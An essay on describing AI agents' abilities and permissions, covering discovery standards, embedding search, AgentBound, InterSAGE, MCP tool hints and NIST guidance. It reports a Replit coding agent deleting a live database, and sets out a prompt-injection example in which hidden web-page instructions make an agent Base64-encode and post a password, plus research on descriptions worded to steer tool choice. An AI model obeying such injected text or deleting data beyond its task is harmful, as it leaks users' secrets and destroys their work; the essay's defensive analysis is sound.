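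These replies are persuasive about what makes a description useful. Someone looking for a way to open coconuts could not find one in a complete record of particle positions, even if the record included the moment when a coconut breaks on an engine block. The replies are less persuasive about whether a definite range of possible uses exists. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, points out that Kauffman's wider theory does not explain what makes some future developments possible and others impossible. Kauffman denies that natural laws determine this, and human intuitions cannot determine it either, because they are products of evolution. But if nothing determines it, anything is possible, which Kauffman presumably does not believe. If something does determine it, there may be a definite set of possible uses, although nobody could write it down.

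The other objection, which a maintainer would make, is that modellers can always add new objects and relations. Only the preprint answers it, in two sentences. Kauffman and Roli reply that whatever a model can deduce is already contained in it, so a new use has to occur in the world before anyone can add a term for it. This is a good reply to someone who hopes to predict new uses, but the maintainers of a skill list only need to keep up with new abilities. The experience of Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, is better evidence than set theory of whether they can.

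### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The first two premises are that uses depend on goals and settings, and that these change in ways nobody foresees. Together they imply that two agents with identical labels may turn out to differ in a way that matters, so no list made today is sure to draw the distinctions people will need later. This is easily confused with the stronger conclusion that no formal description of uses is possible. The logic of affordances is a counterexample to that conclusion, and the set-theoretic argument for it does not work.

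Under the weak conclusion, a list can still be useful for search, and can even cover everything in broad terms. The conclusion is a more serious problem for permissions, where every action on a list may be harmless while some combination of them causes damage nobody anticipated. An evaluator who has tested every ability on a list also cannot infer that the agent has no other dangerous abilities.

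### Whether software can find new uses

Kauffman and Roli's views about software make their argument hard to apply to AI agents. In a story in their preprint, one of a group of mining robots on a distant planet skids into a rock and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit the pieces of obsidian that stick out of rocks there, so the robot can now use it to detect obsidian. After the accident, the robots can add a term for the dent to their control programs. But Kauffman and Roli hold that the robots could not have predicted this use, because their programs can only deduce what follows from the terms they already have.

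Roli and colleagues argue that this limits artificial general intelligence. They say algorithms cannot improvise with whatever is at hand, as organisms can, because an algorithm needs an ontology that specifies in advance which objects, properties and operations exist. If this were true of AI agents, their abilities might be listable after all, because a program could print everything that follows from a fixed set of terms and rules. The list might never end, and for many sets of rules no procedure could confirm that a particular item would never appear on it. But a rule would still generate the list, and Kauffman and Roli say no such rule exists for the uses of an engine block.

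One way to reconcile the two claims is to compare the agent to the engine block and its user to the person who finds uses for it. An engine block cannot work out that it could crack coconuts, but its uses are still indefinite. Suppose a company builds an agent to repair software, and a customer discovers that it also checks the logic of insurance contracts well. The customer found this use, but a registry would still lack a label for it. So the weak conclusion holds for AI agents even if Roli and colleagues are right about algorithms.

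There are also reasons to doubt that algorithms are limited to uses a programmer thought of. That description fits automated planners, for which a programmer defines every object and action. Nobody writes such an ontology for a language model. It has a fixed stock of text fragments, but it can combine them to describe almost anything, including a coconut on an engine block. Being an algorithm therefore does not limit it in this way.

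Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms cannot want anything, and that no feature of the world is therefore more relevant to them than any other. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, similarly argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. But a user can supply the goal, and an agent asked to open a coconut does not need to want one to find a way to do it.

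Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's actions do not arise from its own internal history. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are such a history. This does not answer them, because they have in mind a body that continually rebuilds itself, and weights do not do that. But it is unclear why finding a new use for a tool should require such a body.

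### A test of creative tool use

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested in *CreativityBench* whether language models can find unusual uses for household objects. They first had GPT-5.2 build a database of 3,816 objects divided into 26,238 parts. For each part, the model recorded attributes such as shape, material and rigidity, and then the uses that these attributes make possible. The database contains 157,427 uses, some normal and others improvised, such as using a full vacuum-cleaner bag as a cushion.

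The researchers then produced about 14,000 tasks by working backwards from the uses in the database. For each task, the software picked a use and wrote a situation in which it would be the best solution. It added 3 to 12 other objects as distractors, after a language model had checked that none of them offered a better solution. The model being tested received the situation and the attributes of every part, but not the uses, and had to choose an object and which part of it to use. With about seven parts per object, random guessing would find the right part roughly 1 to 4% of the time.

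| Who answered | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (best of ten models) | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano (lowest on parts) | 57.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| Ten people, on a sample of 100 tasks | 45.0% | 14.6% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that creative tool use remains a major challenge for models. The models did worse on rarer uses, and many of their mistakes came from choosing an object with the wrong shape or material for the job. By the end of 2026, companies had released stronger models than any of the ten tested, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

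People did slightly worse than the average model, which makes the results harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues attribute the lower human scores to the effort of keeping track of so many written attributes. People normally look at objects and pick them up, so the test probably understates their ability to improvise. Still, the results don't support the idea that organisms have an advantage over algorithms at this kind of task.

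CreativityBench is a limited test of whether software can go beyond a list, because every correct answer was in its database before the test began. A model gets no credit for proposing a good use that isn't in the database. The tasks also provide the relevant attributes, so success is compatible with Roli and colleagues' view that algorithms can find only what follows from the properties they are given.

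To build the database, the researchers specified the format and GPT-5.2 filled in the uses, including thousands of unconventional ones. The model therefore produced uses that nobody had listed for it, although many of them may have appeared in its training data. An agent's labels are incomplete if it can do things its developer did not think to write down, even if none of those things is new to the world, as Roli and colleagues could object here.

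### What research on agent directories adds

In *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents*, a review that also proposes a search system, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call descriptions based on static ontologies "inadequate" for agents that keep changing and acquiring new abilities. They state this in one sentence and cite no study for it.

Their own experiment does not test the claim, because it compares their system with two search methods that don't use an ontology. Their system uses a language model to turn agents' profiles into numerical representations. Among 4,000 simulated agents, it ranked the right agent first 58% of the time, against 35% for a keyword search and 36% for a standard search by similarity of meaning. This is evidence that their system searches better than the other two. A direct test would freeze a list of labels, wait for new kinds of request, and then compare how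 often a search by label and a search by description find an agent that can do the work.

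## The case for free descriptions and search

Developers can also describe agents without a list of labels. They write in ordinary language what an agent is for, add a few requests it can handle, and leave the matching to a search engine or a language model. Supporters of this approach argue that software needed agreed categories only because it could not read prose, and language models can. A developer who discovers a new ability can add a sentence about it without waiting for a new version of a vocabulary.

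### What developers write

Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a developer publishes an agent's card as a file at a standard web address. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.ces v1beta.types.AgentSkill* lists the parts of a skill entry on this card. The developer must supply an identifier, name, description and keywords, and may add example prompts and the types of input and output the skill handles.

An agent looking for help cannot see another agent's model, tools or memory, so it relies heavily on these entries when deciding where to send work. The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) therefore calls the example prompts "closer to product copy than to documentation". The card also has a "capabilities" field for protocol features such as push notifications. If a card doesn't declare push notifications, the agent must answer any request for them with a specific error. A skill such as "plans delivery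 routes" is harder to check than this kind of declaration, which a program can test with one request.

Skill packages work similarly. Each contains a SKILL.md file, whose header gives the package's name and describes when to use it. The header of *a2a-protocol*, a package for developers who work with A2A, lists tasks such as building agent cards and sending messages between agents. Audits of these packages examine whether the code matches the header.

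A model can read a few dozen descriptions and choose among them, but not millions. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard, ARD, that moves the choice into a search service. A publisher puts a catalogue on its website, and each entry can include a description and two to five sample queries. Registries collect and index these catalogues. An agent then sends a registry a request such as "find me a flight booking agent" and receives a ranked list, with a relevance score from 0 to 100 for each entry. According to ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, only the top two or three results go into the model's prompt.

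Describing a service for Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) takes far less work than describing it formally in OWL-S. dri.es' *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* reports that adding an entry for a personal website took its owner less than an hour, although the sample queries were "first guesses". API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports a July 2026 check of 37,751 reachable domains that found only nine publishers, four of which had provided no sample queries. The check came only nine weeks after a draft of the standard was published, so it is too early to tell whether ARD will see as little adoption as semantic web services did.

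### How a search compares a request with sample queries

The registry uses an embedding model to turn each sample query into a list of numbers, or vector. When a request arrives, the registry turns it into a vector too and looks for sample queries whose vectors point in a similar direction. ARD leaves the formula to each registry. A common choice is cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is

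similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose someone asks, "Will it be windy in Chicago this afternoon?", and the embedding model turns this into (4, 3). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the ones here are invented, but the sample queries come from the ARD specification:

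| Agent or tool | Sample query | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather server | What is the current wind speed in Chicago | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Weather server | Get the 5-day forecast for Seattle | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| Corporate assistant | Summarize my unread messages from Todd | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |
| Corporate assistant | Help me draft an email to the security working group | (5, −12) | −0.25 |

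For the first row, the calculation is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25. If the registry scores each entry by its best match, the weather server gets 0.96 and the assistant gets 0, so the weather server comes first without anyone having to agree on a category for wind.

Some developers who work with OASF want to add this kind of search to it. In a proposal on the project's issue tracker, they argue that predefined skills miss the nuances of a particular agent, while a free-text description is too loose. Their proposal would let a record list abilities in the developer's own words, each with sample queries. For example, the record for an agent that manages access to a company network might include a request to block social media for the sales department. The developers write that, in their experience, search works much better with sample queries than with descriptions alone. They give no figures,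 so readers can't judge how large the improvement was or whether it would hold for other kinds of agents.

Some independent evidence supports this view. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on thousands of real agents and found that most did better when the index included usage examples as well as descriptions.

A skill label can fail to show what an agent does. AGNTCY's *AI Catalog over Directory* (2026) includes a sample record for a weather agent whose only skill label is "contextual comprehension", a branch of natural language understanding. That label would fit almost any agent built on a language model, but the agent's one-line description, which mentions tracking weather information, makes its purpose clear. AGNTCY now makes OASF records available to ARD clients, so developers can use both labels and prose.

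### Similar wording and different abilities

The similarity calculation uses no information about how well an agent performs. The query "What was the wind speed in Chicago last March?" would probably score highly against the weather server's first sample query, but a server with only live data could not answer it.

Wu and colleagues collected 9,759 agents from public marketplaces, including OpenAI's GPT store, and produced 2,952 concrete tasks. For each task, they ran the 20 agents whose documentation looked most promising, and a language model graded the results. In a check of 500 runs, human judges agreed with the model's grades about 97% of the time. The researchers also wrote 259 broader goals and judged agents on each by their results on about ten concrete tasks.

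They then gave ranking programs 20 agents at a time to put in order, using only the documentation. The scores below measure the quality of the top five places, and a perfect ranking by actual performance would score 100:

| Ranking method | Concrete tasks | Broad goals |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| MiniLM-L12 v2, a small text-matching model | 48.1 | 57.5 |
| Tool-Rank 8B, a model trained to rank tools | 64.4 | 62.0 |
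| GPT-5.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 |

Descriptions therefore contain useful information, but even GPT-5.2 closed only about 30% of the gap between a random order and a perfect one. GPT-5.2 reads English well, so the documentation probably lacks information a reader would need. The grading may also have made the descriptions look more useful than they are, because Wu and colleagues gave only partial credit to agents that completed tasks their documentation did not mention.

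Searching the whole collection was harder. For concrete tasks, the best method scored 37.5 and a simple keyword search scored 32.4, higher than most of the embedding models. For broad goals, where the request and the description are less likely to share words, the best embedding model scored 23.1 and keyword search 16.4. These scores are probably too low, because a method got no credit for finding a capable agent that the researchers had not run.

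An obvious remedy is to test the agents before ranking them. Wu and colleagues had a language model write test prompts for 100 of the broad goals, ran the candidate agents on them and added the responses to the information available for ranking. The top-five score rose by 0.4 to 1.6% for three ranking models and fell by 2.7% for GPT-5.2. These gains are modest, though Wu and colleagues conclude that the method can substantially improve rankings.

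Two to five sample queries also cannot represent everything a general-purpose agent does. The corporate assistant in the ARD example is such an agent, but its sample queries mention only email and messages. If it could also check insurance contracts, a search for that ability would probably miss the assistant. Like fixed labels, sample queries are a short list written in advance. Unlike fixed labels, they let a search match requests that are close to those on the list, but they do not help with abilities that nobody thought to mention.

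### Descriptions written to win selection

Because developers write the descriptions, they can word them to attract work. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how strongly this affects a model's choice of tools. They took 258 user requests from a standard benchmark, each with one tool that could handle it, and gave the model two copies of that tool, one with an edited description.

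When the two descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. Because order mattered this much, the researchers ran every request twice, once with the tools in each order, for a total of 516 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which each model used each version correctly. A model could use both in the same case.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
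|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective one and urges its use whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| States that the tool is actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Adds "Trusted by OpenAI." | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% |
| Adds a usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Combines several edits | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

Adding one sentence of praise to a tool's description gave it more than seven times the use of an identical tool without the praise, and the combined edits gave it more than eleven times. In a wider comparison, all ten models used the praised version more often. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, correctly used the praised version in 87% of cases and the original in none.

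The overall success rate barely changed, because the two tools did the same thing. So the experiment shows that wording can steer a model's choice, but not how often it would lead a model to a worse tool. Newer models may also be harder to sway, but Faghih and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because nothing in current protocols ties a tool's description to what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected by a trusted third party or agreed among many agents.

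A separate search service solves only part of the problem, because the model still reads the last two or three descriptions, and praise in them could influence its choice. Publishers can also exploit the search itself if a registry scores an entry by its best-matching sample query. Adding another query can then never lower the score, so a publisher gains by listing popular requests that its agent handles badly. ARD's recommended limit of five queries reduces this incentive if registries enforce it. Developers can also choose false labels from a fixed vocabulary, but they can't add promotional text to a label.

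### Fixing the structure but not the words

Some proposals combine prose or free wording with a fixed structure. DALIA, which Rodríguez-Sánchez, Ruiz-Zafra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Declarative Agentic Layer for Intelligent Agents in MCP-Based Server Ecosystems*, present as a layer between agents and their tools, specifies which parts a declaration must have but lets developers choose the terms. Their example is an operation for finding restaurants:

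| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | restaurant.search |
| Role and domain | Retrieves information about food |
| Inputs | A place, a date and the number of diners |
| Output | A list of restaurants, named restaurant_list |
| Precondition (optional) | The place is known |
| Postcondition (optional) | There are results to use |

A second operation, restaurant.reserve, takes a restaurant_list and returns a booking confirmation. When a user asks for a table for four, a planner finds a declared task for booking restaurants, which names both operations. It looks in a directory for an agent with access to them, then links the output of the search to the input of the reservation. The planner uses only declared operations, so its plans cannot include a step that no server offers.

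The parts of the declaration closely resemble those of an OWL-S description, but DALIA has no shared ontology to give the terms a common meaning. If another company's reservation service takes an input called "venue_options", the declarations don't specify that a restaurant_list can be used for it. Someone has to supply that link, or a language model has to guess it.

DALIA also does not address what a general-purpose agent can do. It treats agents as executors of declared operations rather than as planners, so they cannot use an ability that nobody has declared. This may be a good tradeoff for restaurant bookings, where the steps are known and mistakes are annoying. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the design makes agents more reliable.

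ARD offers a different compromise, letting a request combine prose with filters. A company can describe the task in a sentence and restrict the results to agents with a particular security audit, which is a matter of fact with an agreed name. IETF's *Agent Discovery Profile* (2026), another draft standard, also supports both. Bu, Guha and Smith's *ARD Specification* (2026), the August version of ARD, lets publishers draw terms from several vocabularies, and a search service indexes the ones it recognises.

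A search engine can also reintroduce a vocabulary internally. Bu and colleagues suggest that a registry might use a language model to convert a request into attributes, such as the domain "travel" and the skill "flight_booking". Publishers never have to use these labels, so the registry can change them at any time. But two registries may then convert the same request into different attributes.

### Where free description is good enough

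Free descriptions are adequate for finding candidate agents when the requester can check the work and try another agent. They also work for requests that no taxonomy covers. Where mistakes would have serious consequences, a search should produce a shortlist of agents to test.

A free description is only the developer's own account of an agent, so it is not adequate for stating what an evaluation has shown. Sample queries are more useful to an evaluator than a bare skill label, because the evaluator can run each one many times and report how often the agent succeeded and under what conditions. But success on five requests that the developer picked is weak evidence about other requests, and no evidence about dangerous abilities, which a developer has little reason to advertise.

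Free descriptions are least suitable for setting permissions. Bu and colleagues specify that nobody should treat a relevance score as a rating of trust or safety, and ARD's FAQ leaves judgments about safety to registries and clients. A description such as "helps with invoices" could apply to an agent that reads invoices or one that pays them. An administrator who granted access based on that description would be relying on text that the developer may have written to win business.

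## The case for fixing permissions instead of abilities

An administrator deciding whether an agent may use the company's accounts needs something more definite than a developer's description. One proposal is to use a fixed vocabulary for permissions only and leave abilities to prose, search and testing.

People design every operation through which a general-purpose agent acts on a computer, although nobody designs the whole range of things it is able to do. An agent cannot open a file unless the operating system provides a way to open files, and it cannot charge a card unless a payment service accepts its request. The people who build these interfaces can list them. A new kind of resource needs an interface before any agent can use it, and whoever builds the interface can add a label at the same time.

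Gaps in a permission list are also safer than gaps in a skill list. Leaving a skill off a list does not stop an agent from using it. But if a permission list omits the camera, and the system blocks everything it has not expressly allowed, the agent cannot use the camera. Someone loses a useful function and will probably complain.

Kauffman and Roli's argument about unforeseeable uses is a weak objection to a fixed list of permissions, because the list isn't meant to cover what an agent does with a file after opening it. But a file can also have unforeseen uses, and these cause problems later.

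### How AgentBound arrived at 18 labels

*AgentBound* develops this idea in detail for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents under the Model Context Protocol. Many of these servers run on the user's computer with all the user's privileges, so a server meant for looking up maps can also read private keys.

The researchers began by searching the literature for uses of agents. They kept 11 papers on technical applications and extracted 16 uses, from legal drafting to traffic planning. They broke each use into actions, such as retrieving a web page or reading a file, and matched every action to the closest Android permission. They then compared the result with macOS's permission model, because most MCP servers run on desktop computers, and so dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged others, such as precise and approximate location. They also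 added permissions for the clipboard, running processes and environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys).

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Files | Read; write; delete |
| System | Read environment variables; set them; run operating-system commands; manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections; incoming connections; Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera; microphone; speaker; screen capture |
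| Other | Location; notifications; read the clipboard; write to the clipboard |

This derivation is some evidence for the proposal. Legal drafting and fraud detection take very different skills, but in the researchers' mapping both need only internet access and permission to read and write files. A short list of resources can therefore cover a long and growing list of tasks. This also makes the labels useless for finding an agent, since they don't distinguish one that drafts contracts from one that detects fraud.

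### From a manifest to an enforced limit

Under AgentBound, a server comes with a manifest, a file containing a short description in English and the labels the server needs. The labels are general, so "write files" does not name a folder. When an agent runs the server, the user turns each label into a runtime permission for a particular resource. The researchers' example is an agent that writes documentation for a body of code, using one server for files and another for web pages:

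| Server | Label in the manifest | Runtime permission the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| FileSystem | Read files | Read the folder that holds the code |
| FileSystem | Write files | Write to the README file |
| Fetch | Outgoing connections | Contact the documentation website |

If the agent requests something outside the manifest, such as an environment variable, AgentBound stops the run. Developers can list permissions in the manifest if they never change, such as the address of the only service a server contacts. If permissions vary, such as access to a different folder each time, users have to approve them at every run.

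AgentBound enforces permissions outside the language model, so a prompt that fools the model cannot change them. It puts each server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. It makes the approved folders visible inside the container and passes in the approved environment variables. It also looks up the network address of each approved site and sets a firewall to block outgoing traffic to any other address.

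Fixed permissions can block an attack that nobody has noticed. For example, one malicious maps server sends requests to an attacker's address instead of to Google. Its code writes that address as a series of character codes so that a person skimming the code won't notice it. A firewall that allows connections only to Google's address would still block the requests.

The enforced limits are coarser than the labels. A folder is either read-only or read-write, so permission to write can in practice also allow deletion. Access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing, and finer control of the clipboard or location would need a separate trusted program. The container also installs the server's software before the firewall rules take effect, so a malicious installation script may briefly be able to use the network.

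To evaluate AgentBound, the researchers downloaded 296 of the 300 most popular servers in a catalogue of about 6,000. Language models drafted a manifest for each server from its code and documentation, and the researchers sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes and confirmed that the vocabulary contained every permission their servers needed. AgentBound blocked most of the attacks in tests on several malicious servers. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

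An 80.9% success rate is good for a draft that a developer will review, but too low for manifests that nobody checks. Labels such as "run operating-system commands" cover so much that few servers could need anything outside them, so the finding that the vocabulary was complete is less impressive than it sounds.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Several parties may have a say in an agent's authority. A developer builds the agent, a company deploys it, and the agent may hand part of its work to another agent. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a protocol under which authority can shrink along the way but never grow. Each agent has a signed identity card that ties it to its developer, code, operator and setting, and its credentials set an outer limit on its permissions. The limit passes through four stages: the developer, the operator, an endorsement stage and the running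 system. If S₁ to S₄ are the sets of permissions at these stages, then

S₄ ⊆ S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁

Suppose the developer signs permissions to read files, write files and use the network, and the operator removes the network permission. No later approval or policy mistake can restore it, because it is missing from the set of permissions the operator signed.

This kind of check works best with a fixed vocabulary. A program can easily confirm that {read files} is a subset of {read files, write files}, but it has to interpret both phrases to confirm that "helps with invoices" falls within "supports the finance team".

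InterSAGE has two levels of access control. The lower level cryptographically verifies identities and signed limits, and the upper level applies each organisation's own policy. A badly written policy can therefore let an agent misuse the permissions it has, but it can't give the agent new ones.

Descriptions of expertise don't need the same protection. Zou and colleagues include semantic tagging in their framework but leave its details for later. These tags could use any wording, such as "maritime law", as long as no access decision depends on them. A wrong tag would then waste a requester's time without giving the agent access to anything.

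Zou and colleagues also want skills to be signed credentials, so that an agent cannot advertise a skill it has no credential for. A signature can prove who issued the credential and to which agent, but not that the agent does the work well. InterSAGE is so far only a design, with detailed proofs and performance tests still to come.

### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

MCP has a much smaller vocabulary for describing the risks of tools, with no enforcement behind it. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains, the model controls which tools to call. A tool's metadata can include four hints about how the tool behaves, which Docs.rs' *ToolAnnotations* lists for programmers:

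| Hint | What it means when true |
|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change anything |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite something |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside sources or parties, such as the web |

By default, a client should assume that a tool the server hasn't annotated makes changes and that those changes may be destructive. In a post about these annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a client could automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask the user to confirm a destructive one.

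Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's developer writes the hints, and a malicious developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. A client that relied on this label would skip the confirmation meant to protect the user. The hints are therefore useful for preventing accidents when the developer is honest, but not for stopping attacks.

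An accurate hint can also leave out a danger. A tool that opens a password file is read-only, for example, but it can expose the passwords. An interest group at the Model Context Protocol is reviewing whether the four hints are adequate, and six proposals to change the annotations are already open.

### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing guidance on the identity and authorization of agents. It consulted the public on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and then began a series of blog posts with *Back to the Future* in August 2026. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* followed in October.

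In the August post, NIST asks organisations to give each agent its own identity and credentials instead of letting it borrow a person's. Credentials should be short-lived and valid only for a particular service, and an agent's authority should shrink when it delegates work. NIST is especially critical of static API keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to a service. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service.

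The post recommends standards that allow narrower grants, such as Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request something as specific as a single payment of a stated amount to a named payee. These standards don't require services to share one list of labels. A payment service can define its own operations and details, and the agent's authority will still be precise. NIST also warns that strict limits may not hold if an agent finds a forgotten credential and uses it to gain more access.

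### Harmless permissions that combine

A set of permissions can be dangerous even if each one is reasonable. Suppose the code folder in AgentBound's example contains a configuration file with a database password, tulip42, and the approved documentation website has a public comment section. An attacker has hidden instructions in a page on that website. The agent reads the page and follows them:

1. It reads the configuration file, which is in the approved folder.
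2. It rewrites the password in Base64, a standard encoding, as dHVsaXA0Mg==.
3. It sends a web request that posts this text as a comment on the approved website, where the attacker can read it.

Neither server exceeds its permissions. FileSystem reads only from the approved folder, and Fetch contacts only the approved website. The password travels between them through the model, which is outside both containers. The encoding step needs no permission because it uses no protected resource, but it defeats any filter that searches outgoing text for the password itself.

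AgentBound would stop a cruder version of this attack. In the researchers' example, a malicious tool description tells the agent to overwrite every file it reads and send the contents to malicious.org. Both actions fail because the code is read-only and the site isn't approved. The agent could still wipe the README file, which the user has allowed it to edit. The researchers accept that access control cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions granted.

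Listing the dangerous chains and forbidding them is impractical because there are too many chains for anyone to review, and many would be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. With n labels there are nᵏ ordered chains of k steps, counting those that repeat a label. AgentBound's 18 labels give 5,832 chains of three steps. A list of 29 labels gives 24,389 chains of three steps and 707,281 of four.

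General rules reduce the work. If one of the 29 labels means reading a secret and another means sending a web request, the rule "never send a request after reading a secret" covers 85 of the 24,389 chains. But it also blocks ordinary work, because programs usually read an API key in order to send it to the service that issued it. The labels record that the agent read a secret and sent a request, but not whether the request contained the secret or whether the recipient was entitled to it.

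### Tracking where data flows

One way to supply the missing information is to track data as the agent works. The MCP post on annotations quotes a suggestion from a reader of the programmer Simon Willison's newsletter. Each tool would have labels for whether it reads private data, whether it exposes the agent to untrusted content and whether it can send data out. The runtime, meaning the software that carries out the agent's calls, would never allow all three in the same chain of actions. Applied to the stolen password, the method works like this:

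| Action | Private data read? | Untrusted content seen? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the web page | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the configuration file | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Encode the password | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send the web request | Yes | Yes | Blocked, or sent to the user for approval |

Three yes-or-no labels have only eight combinations, and the rule forbids one of them, so nobody has to review thousands of chains. Encoding the password doesn't help the attacker, because the runtime tracks what the agent has read instead of searching for the password.

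This approach also blocks many harmless requests. Once the documentation agent has read a private file and an outside web page, it can't send anything without approval, even a search for the name of a function. The runtime could try to mark individual pieces of data instead. But a language model draws on everything in its prompt, and it is hard to establish which parts influenced a given output, so a cautious runtime has to treat the output as influenced by all of them.

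The labels also have to be right. A tool that opens an inbox reads private data and exposes the agent to untrusted content, since anyone can send an email. If the server's developer supplies the labels, clients have the same reason to distrust them as they do the existing hints.

The client probably has to do the tracking. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a version of the protocol without sessions, and Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that servers can now process each request independently of earlier ones. This makes servers easier to run. But even with sessions, a server that received only the requests addressed to it was poorly placed to detect a leak that began in another server, whereas the client handles the requests to both.

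Even perfect tracking of secrets would prevent only leaks. Suppose an agent is allowed to add suppliers to a company's accounts and approve small invoices. It could add a fake supplier and pay it without revealing any private data. To prevent this, the company needs a different rule, which someone has to think of in advance.

### Authority for one task

Another reply is to grant an agent only the permissions one task requires and withdraw them afterwards. If a task needs three of the 29 labels, there are 27 possible chains of three instead of 24,389. The runtime permissions can be narrower too. The documentation agent could have access to the source code but not the configuration file, so it would have no password to leak. AgentBound's approvals at each run are a step in this direction, and NIST recommends giving an agent access only when it needs it.

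Someone still has to work out which permissions the task requires. This is easy for a program that always follows the same steps. For a general-purpose agent, it means predicting how the agent will go about the work, so part of the difficulty of foreseeing what agents can do remains. An agent asked to find out why sales fell may start with the sales database and then discover that it also needs shipping records.

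If the grant is too narrow, the agent has to ask for more. NIST warns that frequent requests cause "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy, which would let a person consider the agent's actions together instead of one at a time.

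A model could draft the plan, but it should finish before the agent reads anything from an untrusted source. Otherwise an attacker's instructions could influence the permissions the agent requests. This approach works better for tasks with predictable steps than for open-ended ones like the sales investigation.

### When one permission admits almost anything

A permission can also be so broad that it conveys very little. AgentBound's list includes running operating-system commands, often through a text interface called a shell. Shell commands can list the files in a folder, delete them, or download a program from the internet. Because almost anything a computer does can start with a command, including this permission brings the list much closer to complete. But a reviewer who sees it in a manifest learns only that the server might do nearly anything.

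The danger of letting an agent run commands depends on what else the system restricts. In AgentBound, commands run inside the container, so a server that may run commands but has no network access cannot download anything. But coding agents often need commands, files and the network together, because they edit code, run tests and install software. An agent with all three permissions is limited mainly by which folders and sites it can reach.

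The researchers mention an incident in which a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while nobody was supposed to change the code. The agent misinterpreted some empty inputs. It didn't have to bypass any restrictions, because its access to the database already allowed deletion.

An administrator could replace the broad label with a list of approved commands. This works for simple commands, such as one that displays the date. But if the list includes Python or anything else that runs programs, the agent can write a program that does what the unlisted commands do. The administrator would then have to judge each program before it ran, and no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do.

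Agents that operate a screen raise the same problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya et al., 2025) points out that these agents bypass the controls that services build into their programming interfaces. An email service may offer separate permissions for reading and sending messages, but an agent working in a browser where the user is already logged in needs neither, because it only has to click and type. The labels "click" and "type" would cover almost everything the agent does on the screen, but an administrator could not use them to allow reading an email while forbidding a reply.

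## Whether terms keep their meaning

An auditor or a search program may read an agent's label after the vocabulary has changed. The label is useful only if it still means what the developer who applied it meant. Supporters of a fixed vocabulary want to keep adding labels as agents gain abilities, but a new label can change what the older ones convey. Agent vocabularies are young, so the best evidence comes from medicine and biology, where people have maintained shared vocabularies for decades and researchers have measured the effects of changing them.

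### Three causes of drift

Drift is a change in what a label refers to while the label stays the same. The simplest cause is an edit to the definition. If a maintainer decides that "translation" should also cover interpreting speech, every text translator with that label will seem to handle speech too, although nobody has changed its record.

A label can also drift when the maintainers leave its definition alone but change its neighbours. This happens most clearly with catch-all categories, which medical classifications often call "not elsewhere classified". If D is the whole subject area and C₁ to Cₙ are the named categories, the catch-all is whatever remains:

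R = D \ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

Each new category narrows what the "other" category covers. Suppose a directory has 100 agents under "other language skills", and 30 of them write poetry. The maintainers then add a "poetry" label. New poetry agents get that label, but the 30 old records still have "other", so a search for "poetry" misses them. Anyone counting new registrations will also see "other" become less common, even if developers are building the same mix of agents as before.

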